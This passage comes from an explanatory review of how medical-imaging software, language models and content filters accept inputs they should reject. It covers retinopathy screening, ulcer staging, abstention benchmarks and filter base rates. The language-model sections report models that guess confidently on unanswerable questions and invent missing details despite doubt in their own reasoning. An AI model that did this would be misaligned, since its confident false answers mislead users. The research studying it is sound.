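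Guerin and colleagues tested the monitor on 420 pictures, 350 of them artificially degraded. When they scored each candidate landing zone separately and ignored wrongly rejected zones, the safety gain was 0.805 and the residual hazard was 0.195. When they scored the place where the drone would actually land, the safety gain was 0.108 and the residual hazard was 0.212. The two scores use different scales, but on the second, most of the original hazard remained. Safety gain can be negative for a picture if the monitor rejects a good zone and leaves the drone with a worse one.

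## Medical image readers given pictures they cannot judge

The main example here is screening for diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the small blood vessels of the retina at the back of the eye. Screening programmes photograph the retina to find people who need treatment before they lose their sight. A cataract, a narrow pupil or poor focus can make the photograph unreadable. The software then has to detect the problem, and the clinic can usually take another photograph.

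### One photograph, from quality check to grade

Pinto, Olazarán and colleagues (2025), in *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence*, describe NaIA-RD, which a Spanish hospital has used since July 2020 to help general practitioners decide whom to refer to an ophthalmologist. A nurse usually takes two pictures of each eye, one centred on the macula (the area of sharpest vision) and one on the optic disc. The software then works in four steps:

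1. A field classifier selects the picture that best matches each of the two standard views.
2. A gradability classifier checks whether at least 80% of the back of the eye is visible in the macula picture.
3. A disease classifier checks both pictures for signs of more than mild retinopathy.
4. NaIA-RD proposes a referral if either picture shows such signs or if the macula picture fails the quality check. Otherwise it proposes no referral.

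The disease classifier runs even on pictures that fail the quality check. Pinto and colleagues warn that it can return a negative result when the retina is barely visible. One visible lesion, such as a haemorrhage, is enough for a positive result even in a poor picture, but a negative result is justified only if most of the retina is visible, so poor pictures tend to produce false negatives.

The quality check caught 85.8% of the ungradable validation pictures. The other 14.2% passed, which left the decision to the disease classifier alone.

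Suppose a cataract hides advanced retinopathy in a picture of the eye. If the software rejects the picture, the operator can widen the pupil with eye drops and try again, and if that fails, an ophthalmologist can examine the eye. If the software reports "no disease", the patient goes home, and in England the next screening is normally one or two years away. Even a false report of disease would be safer, because somebody would look at the eye. *Clinical evaluation of AI-assisted screening for diabetic retinopathy in rural areas* shows an eye that the software graded as free of disease although it had proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced stage. The study attributes some errors to clouding inside the eye in pictures that the software had accepted.

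### How scoring changes the reported sensitivity

Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. Both depend on how a study counts patients who get no grade.

In *Customizing AI-based screening with real-world data*, Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues (2025) tested IDx-DR on 1,716 patients at a German diabetes hospital. IDx-DR either grades a patient's pictures or reports that it cannot analyse them. An ophthalmologist examined every patient through dilated pupils, so the study has a diagnosis even for patients whose pictures IDx-DR could not analyse.

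IDx-DR graded 183 of the 313 patients with more than mild retinopathy, and flagged 165 of those 183. The other 130 had poor, incomplete or missing pictures, as did 441 of the 1,403 patients with mild retinopathy or none. The table shows the results under three ways of scoring these 571 patients. The last row is hypothetical, because IDx-DR does not force a grade.

| Patients without a grade | Sensitivity | Specificity |
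|---|---|---|
| Excluded | 165 / 183 = 90.2% | 798 / 962 = 83.0% |
| Counted as positive and referred | 295 / 313 = 94.2% | 798 / 1,403 = 56.9% |
| Forced to a grade, always "no disease" | 165 / 313 = 52.7% | 1,239 / 1,403 = 88.3% |

Poschkamp and colleagues report a sensitivity of 90.2%, and one of 52.7% across all patients, counting a missing grade as a failure to detect disease. If forced grading flagged half of the 130 ungraded patients with disease, sensitivity across all patients would be about 73%.

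Counting missing grades as positive is reasonable if the clinic actually refers those patients. Specificity then has to be reported alongside sensitivity, since a system that rejected every picture would reach 100% sensitivity. Excluding patients without a grade measures the classifier only on readable pictures and leaves out a group with more disease than average. About 23% of these patients had more than mild retinopathy, compared with 16% of those with a grade.

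These calculations concern pictures the software declined to grade. To measure unsafe acceptance, researchers also need to know which pictures a person would have declined to grade.

### Pictures that human graders could not read

*Prospective evaluation of an artificial intelligence-enabled algorithm for automated diabetic retinopathy screening* (Heydon, Egan and colleagues, 2021) tested a program called EyeArt on 30,405 screening episodes from three English programmes. An episode is one patient's screening visit, with all its pictures. Trained graders assessed the same episodes, and the study included those they found ungradable. It classed EyeArt's results as negative or positive, counting technical failures as positive because a person would have to look at them.

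The graders found 739 episodes ungradable. EyeArt gave a positive result or a technical failure for 661 of these and a negative result for 78. Its unsafe acceptance rate was therefore 10.6% (95% confidence interval about 8.5% to 13.0%). The 78 episodes are 0.26% of the total, so they would hardly change the accuracy.

The reported sensitivity of 95.7% for referable retinopathy (disease serious enough for a hospital referral) counts ungradable episodes as cases to detect. On readable episodes alone, sensitivity was 98.8% (1,446 of 1,463). EyeArt missed 17 readable cases, all mild-to-moderate retinopathy with signs of disease at the macula. Over four fifths of the misses behind the 95.7% figure were therefore unsafe acceptances, in which EyeArt failed to flag an ungradable episode.

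It is unclear how often EyeArt recognised that a picture was unreadable, because its positive results include both technical failures and apparent disease. EyeArt also flagged 46% of the readable episodes without referable disease, so it may have flagged some of the 661 unreadable episodes because it mistook them for disease. Either way, a person would have checked the pictures. But if a developer made the disease threshold stricter to reduce false alarms, some of those unreadable episodes could become negative.

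Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues (2025), in *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, compared eight commercial systems on 201,438 visits in North East London. They too counted technical failures as positive, but their headline sensitivities exclude visits that human graders found ungradable. They also report sensitivities with those visits included, so readers can work out how each system handled those visits.

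Subtracting the graded visits from the total leaves 5,622 ungradable ones. The system from NEC flagged 98.7% of the 24,479 visits with referable disease, or about 24,160. When the ungradable visits are included, it flagged 95.9% of 30,101, or about 28,870. It therefore flagged about 4,710 of the ungradable visits and accepted the other 16%. The last column applies this calculation to every system.

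| System | Headline sensitivity | With ungradable visits | Visits without referable disease flagged | Ungradable visits accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 98.7% | 95.9% | 69.5% | 16% |
| EyeArt 3.0 | 98.2% | 97.8% | 39.8% | 4% |
| EyeCheckup AI | 95.8% | 92.3% | 60.1% | 23% |
| OphtAI | 89.8% | 83.5% | 25.5% | 44% |
| DRISTi | 87.2% | 83.0% | 44.0% | 35% |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 80.3% | 19.1% | 49% |
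| MONA | 84.2% | 75.2% | 13.5% | 64% |
| Retmarker | 83.7% | 78.5% | 24.6% | 44% |

NEC accepted about four times as many unreadable visits as EyeArt, yet a buyer who looked only at headline sensitivity would slightly prefer NEC. NEC also raised far more false alarms on readable visits, so a system's general tendency to flag pictures does not fully explain how it handles unreadable ones.

Leaving these visits out also affects some patients more than others. For MONA, it raises sensitivity by 2.8 percentage points among patients under 30 and by 17.1 points among those aged 75 or over. A likely reason is cataracts, which Rudnicka and colleagues expected to make older patients' retinas harder to see.

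### The price of a strict quality check

*Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) covers 875 patients at the same German hospital. The study's dates fall within those of Poschkamp and colleagues' study, so the two groups of patients probably overlap. IDx-DR graded 555 patients (63.4%) and could not analyse the pictures of 228 (26.1%). The examiners could not get any picture from the remaining 92 (10.5%).

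Ophthalmologists later tried to read the same pictures. The reported percentages imply that they couldn't read the pictures of about 188 of the 228 rejected patients either, so perhaps the other 40 rejections were too strict. Although IDx-DR rejected more than a quarter of patients, it still graded about 22 whose pictures the ophthalmologists found unreadable, or roughly one in ten of the unreadable cases.

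Much of the loss came from how the staff took the pictures. Hunfeld and colleagues did not use eye drops to widen the pupils, because the drops can be risky for some patients, and did not allow a retake after IDx-DR had rejected a picture. IDx-DR could grade only 32% of patients whose pupils were narrower than 3 mm. With practice, a medical student went from having 46.9% of patients' pictures rejected on the first day to none on the fourth. The student took about two to four minutes to take a full set of pictures, so a second attempt would often take little time.

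In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, IDx-DR advised the operator to dilate the pupils when the pictures were inadequate, and image quality was sufficient in 96.1% of cases. This is not a controlled comparison, because the patients differed, but it suggests that the 26.1% would fall if clinics allowed dilating drops and retakes.

Poschkamp and colleagues also tested RetCAD, which gives a disease score even for pictures that it marks as too poor to use. They calculated how many patients would need an ophthalmologist if a clinic referred everyone with a positive result or no result:

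| System and threshold | Patients referred | Severe cases missed |
|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | 900 | 2 |
| RetCAD, standard threshold | 369 | 13 |
| RetCAD, lowered threshold | 766 | 2 |

The forced grades can't fully explain the difference of 11 missed cases between the first two rows, because RetCAD also missed only two severe cases once the researchers lowered its threshold for disease. They chose that threshold using the same patients, so it may work less well elsewhere.

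### Pressure-ulcer stages on healthy skin

Software can also fail on a clear picture if the condition it grades is absent. A pressure ulcer is an injury to the skin or the tissue under it, caused by sustained pressure, and clinicians grade its severity in stages. *A Candidate Verification Gate for Reducing False-Positive Staging* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2026) studies a phone application from a South Korean hospital. A detector draws boxes around possible ulcers, and a classifier with no label for "not an ulcer" gives each box a stage from 1 to 4.

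Without a further check, the application assigned a stage to 269 of 1,138 pictures labelled as normal skin (23.6%). Those pictures contained 345 false boxes. The classifier's confidence in the stages it gave them averaged 80% and exceeded 99% for 16% of the boxes. As with unknown classes, the probabilities only compare the labels on the list.

Raising the detector's own threshold from 0.20 to 0.40 reduced the affected pictures to 141, but in a larger set of ulcer pictures it also lowered the number of detected ulcers from 280 to 254 out of 311. Han and colleagues instead tested a gate between the detector and the stage classifier:

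1. The detector proposes a box.
2. The gate examines the box and a narrow margin around it, and gives an acceptance score.
3. If the score is at least 0.70, the stage classifier assigns a stage. Otherwise the box gets no stage.

The gate was trained to accept pictures of ulcers and reject background pictures. Most of the background pictures came from boxes that a detector had wrongly drawn around healthy skin or red or round objects such as tomatoes. The gate therefore had information about false detections that the stage classifier never received.

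With the gate, 54 normal-skin pictures (4.7%) were still assigned a stage. When Han and colleagues set thresholds that kept at least 95% of the detected ulcers, the gate let through 9% of the false boxes, while scores based on the stage classifier's confidence let through 69% to 73%.

The gate also suppressed two of the 131 real ulcers the detector had found, one at Stage 1 and one at Stage 3. Han and colleagues later removed the Stage 1 picture from their main analysis because a related file appeared in the gate's development data. In the corrected analysis, the gate kept 106 of 107 ulcers, but the researchers still discuss both losses as safety concerns. The two ulcers had acceptance scores of 0.05 and 0.07, so having a nurse review boxes with scores near 0.70 would not have recovered them.

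The application hides rejected boxes and has no way to recover them. A nurse sees the same result whether the gate has rejected an ulcer or the detector has found nothing, so nobody knows when a label is missing. By contrast, when a runtime monitor withholds a label, its absence alerts the rest of the system. Han and colleagues propose keeping the rejected boxes for a clinician to inspect, but they have not tested this.

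The gate was much worse at rejecting other kinds of wounds. The application assigned a pressure-ulcer stage to 178 of 328 pictures of diabetic foot ulcers (54%). Among the wounds the detector located correctly, the gate accepted 122 of 147. It had learned to separate wounds from background, which is not enough to identify a wound's cause.

A separate gate may not be necessary. After Han and colleagues retrained the detector with background pictures, it drew false boxes on 62 normal-skin pictures instead of 268, and found 106 of 110 ulcers instead of 107. Both approaches need testing on new patients, because the original detector was trained on every ulcer picture in the main comparison. The ulcer pictures came from the hospital and the normal-skin pictures from a public collection, so the gate may also have learned differences between cameras or backgrounds.

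### Errors on brain scans with a right answer

*Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification* (Alshamlan, 2026) tested a classifier on 1,000 brain scans, each showing one of three types of tumour or no tumour. The classifier got 34 scans wrong, an accuracy of 96.60%.

Alshamlan then withheld a prediction if its highest softmax score was below 0.6 or if the probability was spread too widely over the four classes. The rule gave these results:

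| | Issued | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 960 | 6 |
| Wrong | 22 | 12 |

Selective risk fell from 3.40% to 2.24%. Withholding 18 predictions at random would have caught fewer than one error on average, so the confidence scores were useful, but nearly two thirds of the errors still got through.

All 22 were accepted errors, which a better classifier could have avoided. Healthy skin has no ulcer stage, so better staging could not produce a correct answer for it. The brain-scan test included no scans from outside the four classes, so it did not measure unsafe acceptance.

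The reduction in errors is also uncertain. Alshamlan tested only one pair of thresholds and could not rule out that someone had chosen them using the test scans. The scans carried no patient identifiers, so several may have come from the same person.

A second classifier in the study, which separated high-grade from low-grade gliomas (a type of brain tumour), was 74.0% accurate. Labelling every picture high-grade would have been 79.5% accurate. The classifier correctly labelled only 9% of the low-grade pictures.

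### From a wrong output to harm

Heydon and colleagues ran EyeArt alongside normal care, so its 78 negative results on unreadable episodes did not affect any patient. Their data don't show how many of those patients had retinopathy, because human graders recorded each episode only as "ungradable".

At the German hospital, 23% of the patients without a grade had more than mild retinopathy. If the same share of the 78 did, roughly 18 people with disease would have received false reassurance. But the German patients were much sicker overall, and reducing the estimate in proportion to the lower rate of disease among the readable English episodes gives about 5. How many of these people would be harmed depends on how fast their disease progresses, whether they return for the next screening and whether anyone notices a problem sooner.

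Rudnicka and colleagues found that, among 18,887 visits by patients with referable disease and good eyesight, each system gave a negative result for 5 to 24 cases that the screening service had referred urgently. These counts give some evidence of how serious the missed disease was, but they cover only readable pictures and do not show how a delay would have affected the patients' sight.

Studies of stored pictures also cannot show how staff would respond to the software. A nurse might ignore a Stage 3 label on healthy skin, or notice an ulcer that the gate had suppressed. Pinto and colleagues found that doctors using NaIA-RD in routine practice agreed with at least 94.6% of its proposals not to refer. Agreement with its proposals to refer ranged from 23.4% to 86.6%, depending on the doctor. The high agreement on non-referrals may mean that the software was nearly always right, or that doctors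 seldom questioned reassuring results, in which case human review would catch few unsafe acceptances.

To measure harm, researchers would have to follow patients after a wrong result and record when they received the right diagnosis, what treatment they needed and how much sight they lost. The study would have to be very large, because at the rate Heydon and colleagues found, 1,000 screening episodes would include only two or three unsafe acceptances, and possibly none involving a patient with disease.

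## Language models asked questions that have no answer

A question with no answer can read like any other, whereas an ungradable photograph often looks dark or blurred. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) gives the example of a mathematics problem that defines a number x and then asks for x² + y without defining y. A language model can work out x, assume a value for y and confidently answer with a number. How often it does this depends partly on how its developers score wrong answers.

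### Why guessing pays

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing never lowers the expected score. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare this to students guessing in an exam. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

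Suppose two models each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly without guessing. Model A abstains on the other 400, while model B guesses and gets 40 right. B scores 640 to A's 600, despite giving 360 wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues argue that a few extra tests for false statements can't offset this incentive to guess, so the main tests need a different scoring rule.

One such rule gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer. Answering then earns p − λ(1 − p) on average, which is more than zero when

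p > t, where t = λ / (1 + λ).

This t, the break-even confidence, is 50% when λ is 1, 67% when λ is 2 and 90% when λ is 9. With no penalty, t is zero, so a model should always answer. The formula is Chow's rule on a different scale, and the character reader's 95% threshold corresponds to a λ of 19. When λ is 1, model A still scores 600, but model B drops to 280.

In *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, Ravikumar (2026) applied this rule to published results from 2024 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The models are long out of date, so the table only illustrates the scoring. It shows five of the eight models, with their ranks among the eight in brackets.

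| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | 9.2% | −5.4 (1st) | −53.5 (5th) |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | −22.6 (6th) | −83.4 (6th) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% | −7.2 (2nd) | −43.3 (3rd) |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7% | 19.3% | 75.0% | −13.6 (4th) | −32.9 (1st) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 19.6% | 75.3% | −14.5 (5th) | −34.1 (2nd) |

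GPT-4o ranks second on accuracy but sixth after rescoring because it almost never declined. When the penalty doubles, the two models that declined three quarters of the questions rank highest. Every score is negative, so a program that declined everything would have beaten all eight models. A model beats that program only if its accuracy on the questions it attempts exceeds t, and the highest such accuracy was 47.0%. The rescoring uses each model's original responses, so it can't show how the models would have behaved if their developers had trained them with a penalty.

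### Confidence in an answer that cannot be right

If a question has no answer, the probability p of answering correctly is zero, so even a small penalty for wrong answers makes abstaining the better choice. But a model can use its confidence to decide when to abstain only if that confidence is lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, found that it is often no lower.

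Wagner tested five language models from three families, with 2 to 14 billion parameters, on questions from the SelfAware collection. Each model received 150 answerable and 150 unanswerable questions, except one, which received 120 of each. The models answered 28% to 42% of the answerable questions correctly. This produced three groups of questions: answered correctly, answered wrongly and unanswerable.

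Wagner recorded two signals for every question. Answer confidence came from the probabilities the model gave to the words of its answer. The internal state was the list of numbers inside the network after the model had read the question and before it began to answer. Wagner then trained the same type of simple classifier on each signal, once to separate right answers from wrong ones and once to separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones. The table gives the classifiers' AUROC on questions held back from training.

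| Signal and task | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer confidence, right or wrong | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Answer confidence, answerable or not | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Internal state, right or wrong | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Internal state, answerable or not | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

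Answer confidence identified wrong answers fairly well, except in the largest model, but identified unanswerable questions little better than guessing. On Gemma, average confidence was 0.77 standard deviations above the reference level for right answers, 0.23 below it for wrong answers and 0.05 below it for answers to unanswerable questions. A threshold that rejects most unanswerable questions therefore also rejects many right answers.

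The answerability classifier's training labels grouped correctly and wrongly answered questions together, which might explain why it did not separate them. Wagner tested this by leaving all the wrongly answered questions out of training. The classifier still grouped them with the correctly answered ones, and separated them from the unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.97 or 0.98.

### How much of the internal signal is wording

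The figures of 0.97 to 0.99 are much weaker evidence than they appear. SelfAware takes its answerable and unanswerable questions from different sources, and many of the unanswerable ones are philosophical. A classifier that used only which words a question contained, and no language model, reached 0.87. Much of the information found in the internal states may therefore have been about the question's topic or style.

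CREPE is a harder test because all its questions come from users of the same Reddit forum. About a quarter contain a false premise. Wagner drew 500 of these and 500 ordinary questions. Wording alone reached only 0.59 here, and classifiers trained on answer confidence reached 0.50 to 0.58. The two methods that used internal states did better, at 0.69 to 0.78, but fell far short of the near-perfect separation on SelfAware.

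Asking the models directly whether a question rested on a false premise worked less well, with an AUROC of 0.43 to 0.67. Wagner also instructed Llama 3.1 8B to point out any false assumption instead of answering. It flagged 74% of the false premises, but also 57% of the sound questions, and one response contained the false claim that Neosporin is not an antibiotic. Wagner then gave the instruction only for the 35% of questions that looked most suspicious based on the model's internal state. This made the model more selective, flagging only 14% of the sound questions, but it also flagged only 42% of the false premises.

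### A separate limit for each kind of failure

Wagner's method for deciding when to answer uses two thresholds. The system answers only if the question's answerability score and the model's answer confidence both pass. It has two limits to meet:

- The system may answer at most 15% of the unanswerable questions. This is the unsafe acceptance rate.
- The system may answer at most 50% of the answerable questions that the model gets wrong.

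Wagner chose the thresholds on one set of questions, froze them, and checked both limits on a second set with the kind of binomial bound that Geifman and El-Yaniv used for a single risk. Each bound had a 5% chance of failing, so both hold together with at least 90% confidence. Wagner used a third set to measure how many of the model's correct answers the system still issued.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the second set contained 41 unanswerable questions. The system answered none of them, so the upper limit on its unsafe acceptance rate was 7%. It issued 3 of the model's 18 wrong answers, for an upper limit of 38%. On the third set, it issued 12 of the model's 16 right answers (75%). A single threshold on answer confidence also met both limits but issued only 5 of the 16. A learned score that merged the two signals issued 13, so two separate thresholds do not always keep the most right answers. They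 do let an operator see which kind of failure each threshold controls.

The results for the other models were weaker. For Qwen2.5 14B, the two-threshold system met both limits and issued 8 of 17 right answers. It failed at least one limit for each of the remaining three models, though it missed only narrowly for Gemma, with an upper limit of 52% on wrong answers. When Wagner tried limits below 50% on wrong answers, this method did not meet them for any model, partly because the second set contained only 18 to 23 wrong answers.

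With samples this small, the results depend on how the questions are divided. Wagner repeated the whole procedure on 100 random divisions for four of the models. Llama passed both checks in 68 of the divisions and Gemma in 18. Whenever a system passed, its unsafe acceptance rate on the third set stayed within the 15% limit.

On CREPE, a threshold on the internal signal kept answers to false-premise questions below the same 15% limit for four of the five models, but those four answered only 9% to 25% of the sound questions. An internal signal with an AUROC of 0.7 can support a guarantee, but few users would accept an assistant that declined to answer three quarters of their sound questions.

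### AbstentionBench and the effect of reasoning training

The models in Wagner's study were small, and larger ones might assess themselves better. Kirichenko and colleagues tested models of many sizes on AbstentionBench, which combines 20 datasets and has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. The reasons for abstaining fall into six groups: nobody knows the answer, the premise is false, the model's information may be out of date, the answer is a matter of opinion, the context lacks a necessary detail, or the user's intention is unclear. They made some of the mathematics and science questions unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question.

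The main measure was the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained, or one minus the unsafe acceptance rate. It ranged from almost 100% on one set of questions about unknown facts to almost zero on MediQ, a medical dataset. Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters abstained at nearly the same average rate. Accuracy did not reliably predict abstention either. More accurate models abstained more often on mathematics problems with missing data, but less often on questions about recent events.

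In two pairs of models, each with a reasoning version and an ordinary one, training to reason step by step lowered abstention by 24% on average. The reasoning versions often invented details missing from the question, sometimes after expressing doubt in their written reasoning. Letting them reason for longer raised accuracy but generally reduced abstention further. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models had internal information about whether a problem was solvable but failed to abstain explicitly.

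One explanation is that reasoning training usually rewards only a correct final answer, so a model gets no more reward for abstaining than for answering wrongly. The models originally tested in AbstentionBench are now old, and their scores are weak evidence about current systems, but the beam tests show that a capable newer model can still fail to reject impossible problems.

### Training a model to give up

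*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, published in October 2026, changes the reward to 1 for a right answer, c for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, so the break-even confidence is c. Setting c to 0.8 has the same effect as a penalty λ of 4.

Standard reinforcement learning handled this reward badly. With c at 0.4, one small language model learned to abstain on every training problem. Once a model abstains almost always, it produces too few attempts for the training to learn from, and the pressure to change fades. The new method instead maximises, for each problem,

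(1 − c) log S + c log(1 − E),

where S is the probability of a right answer and E the probability of a wrong one. As S approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so the pressure to find right answers remains. The same small model then reached 21% right answers with 58% abstentions.

A larger model, with 4 billion parameters, attempted problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. Switching from the boldest setting to the most cautious cut its error rate from 79.1% to 8.9% and its success rate by only 3.1 percentage points, so it must have abstained on at least 73% of its attempts at the cautious setting. Every AIME problem has an answer, so the model's wrong answers were all accepted errors.

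AbstentionBench tests for unsafe acceptance, and its unanswerable questions were not part of the training. The reported score, F1, combines the share of abstentions that were correct with the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. F1 rose from 0.472 at a low setting of c to 0.677 at the most cautious setting, compared with 0.590 for an ordinary instruction-following model of the same size. The gain is modest. A program that always abstained would have an F1 of about 0.62 on a single pool in which 44.7% of the prompts are unanswerable, as in this version of the benchmark. This comparison is rough because the published scores are averages.

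Liang, Zhai and Kang trained a model on both unanswerable and answerable questions. On unanswerable questions, the model received a reward of 0.3 for "I don't know" and another 0.7 for correctly naming what was missing. On answerable questions, it received 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for "I don't know". This reward discourages answering unanswerable questions but still favors guessing on answerable ones.

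Suppose a model can name the missing information and assigns probability q to a question being unanswerable. If it cannot answer correctly, abstaining earns an average reward of q − (1 − q) and guessing earns nothing, so it should abstain when q exceeds 50%. If it would always answer correctly when an answer exists, the threshold rises to 67%. Liang, Zhai and Kang report that their 3-billion-parameter model handled unanswerable questions about as well as much larger systems, including DeepSeek-R1. A developer who mainly wanted to prevent wrong answers to ordinary questions would need a different reward.

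### When the evidence is misleading

Many assistants search a collection of documents and give the model the passages they find. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) tested three small models with the same questions and different passages. In the "missing" condition, none of the five passages contained the answer. In the "misleading" condition, Setiawan replaced the right answer in one passage with a wrong answer of the same type, and the other four passages contained no answer. For example, a passage about the singer Tami Lynn was changed to name Anne Archer instead.

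The models were instructed to abstain if the passages did not contain enough information. When the evidence was missing, they answered at most about 1% of the questions. When it was misleading, they answered 41.6%, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted name. The table compares this instruction with four other approaches. Its last column gives the share of right answers from good passages that each approach withheld. This share is zero by definition for the plain instruction to abstain, because it supplied the right answers used for comparison.

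| Approach | Misleading cases answered | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction to abstain | 58.2% | 0.2% |
| Abstain if information is insufficient | 41.6% | 0% |
| Reason about sufficiency first | 37.8% | 5.3% |
| Abstain if the model's answer from memory differs | 13.3% | 49.8% |
| Abstain if a passage contradicts the answer from memory | 14.0% | 31.0% |

Reasoning first helped little, because the altered passage contained enough information to answer the question. The last two approaches test for a conflict by having the model answer the same question without any passages. They catch many planted answers, but they also reject good passages whenever the model's memory is wrong. Setiawan presents them as diagnostic tests, not as solutions ready for use.

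Some of these answers may not have been the model's failure. The instructions also told the models to use only the passages, and a model that repeats "Anne Archer" has done that. Without passages, the models answered only 12% of these questions correctly, so they usually lacked the knowledge to spot the change. The assistant as a whole still gives the user a false answer, but the remedy may have to come from a second source rather than a more cautious model.

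### No wrong number, and nine answers too many

In *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy*, Lee (2026) studied a system that turns business questions into database queries. If a company asks for a figure that its database can't supply, a query may still run and return a plausible number. Lee's system, QueryProof, uses a language model with 7 billion parameters to match terms and write the query, and fixed rules to decide whether to answer. For instance, it abstains if the question is about a period the database doesn't cover. If "revenue" matches two defined measures, it asks which one the user means.

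Lee tested it once on 80 questions about invented companies.

| Kind of question | Total | Answer returned | No answer returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 40 | 24, all correct | 16 |
| Ambiguous | 16 | 4 | 12 |
| Unanswerable | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Asking for a forbidden action | 8 | 0 | 8 |

A test with only the 40 answerable questions would have shown no wrong numbers and a coverage of 60%. But the system also answered 9 of the 16 unanswerable questions, an unsafe acceptance rate of 56%, so more than a quarter of all its answers should not have been given. Its error rate on answerable questions is also uncertain, since 24 answers without an error are compatible with a rate of up to about 12%. A model with 32 billion parameters, working without QueryProof's rules, answered all of the unanswerable questions.

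Lee also tried a confidence score fitted only to answers to answerable questions, so the fitting data included no answers to questions that the system should have declined. When tested on all 37 returned answers, this score ranked them much worse than the simple hand-made score it replaced, with an AURC of 0.436 against 0.164 (lower is better).

The evidence is narrow. Lee designed the databases, the rules and the test, and was the only person accountable for the labels. Before the test, Lee found and removed five phrases in the system's vocabulary that could only have come from the test questions. These phrases matched all 16 ambiguous questions. Lee acknowledges that removing them could not undo other design choices made with knowledge of the test.

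### Who decides that a question has no answer

The unsafe acceptance rate depends on how someone labels each question, and that label often depends on what information is available. Ravikumar separates questions that the situation makes unanswerable, such as what time it is when the model has no clock, from questions that a particular model can't answer because it never learned the fact. A tester can label the first kind once and reuse the labels for every model. A question of the second kind is still admissible, so a wrong answer to it is an accepted error.

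AbstentionBench does not always follow this division. For one dataset, it counts a question as unanswerable if the answer has changed since the model's training data ended. A question that is inadmissible for an old model can therefore be admissible for a newer one, or for the same model with web search.

Ambiguous questions are another source of disagreement. AbstentionBench includes unclear intentions among its reasons to abstain, but Liang, Zhai and Kang exclude them from their definition of unanswerable questions. Lee requires the model to ask for clarification. When Lee labeled 50 questions a second time without seeing the first labels, four labels changed. All four changes involved ambiguous questions, and the 15 unanswerable questions kept their labels. A second person might have disagreed with Lee's first labels more often.

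Evaluators also have to decide whether a response counts as an answer. In the example of the dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, suppose the model tells the owner that a 20 kg dog would need 100 mg, but that the actual dose depends on the dog's weight. AbstentionBench counts caveats and partial answers as abstention. *Abstain-R1* requires an explicit "I don't know" in a set format, so the same response would count as an unsafe acceptance under its rule.

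AbstentionBench uses another language model as a judge to decide whether an answer counts as an abstention, and the judge agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample. If the judge errs equally often in both directions, a model that truly abstains on 90% of the unanswerable questions would appear to abstain on about 80%, and one that abstains on 20% would appear to abstain on about 27%. Such errors understate the difference between good and bad models.

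## Content filters and answer checkers

The judge in AbstentionBench chooses between two verdicts, and many AI services use two-verdict programs as safeguards. A content filter admits or blocks what users send to a model or what the model writes back, and an answer checker accepts or rejects a proposed answer. These programs exist to keep things out, like the safety wrappers around classifiers in cars and aircraft. Tests of them therefore normally include inputs they should reject, but accuracy on those tests can still hide unsafe acceptance.

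### When harmful inputs are rare

Suppose a service receives 100,000 inputs, 1 in 1,000 of them harmful. One operator admits everything. Another uses a filter that misses 5% of the harmful inputs and blocks 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Admit everything | Filter |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful inputs admitted | 100 | 5 |
| Harmless inputs blocked | 0 | 999 |
| Accuracy | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| Unsafe acceptance rate | 100% | 5% |

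The filter is less accurate than having no filter. To match the accuracy of having no filter while still catching the same 95 harmful inputs, it could block no more than 95 harmless inputs, which is fewer than 1 in 1,000 of them.

However, the filter blocks 10.5 harmless inputs for each harmful one it catches, so about 91% of the inputs it blocks are harmless. It is worth using only if admitting a harmful input is more than 10.5 times as bad as blocking a harmless one.

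A vendor could also truthfully claim that 99.995% of the inputs the filter admits are harmless, since only 5 of the 98,906 are harmful. But the figure would be 99.9% without any filter. The unsafe acceptance rate is 5%, because the filter admitted 5 of the 100 inputs it should have blocked.

### Models that check their own answers

An answer checker is often the same model that produced the answer. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, tested this arrangement on questions about medical images. They used six small, openly available models and five datasets, which gave 30 model-dataset settings. Each model first answered a question. In a fresh session, the same model then received the image, the question and the proposed answer, and judged whether the answer was correct.

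A false acceptance here is the checker's approval of a wrong answer, and the false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers it approves. This is an unsafe acceptance for the checker, which should reject wrong answers, but an accepted error for the system as a whole, because the medical question had a right answer.

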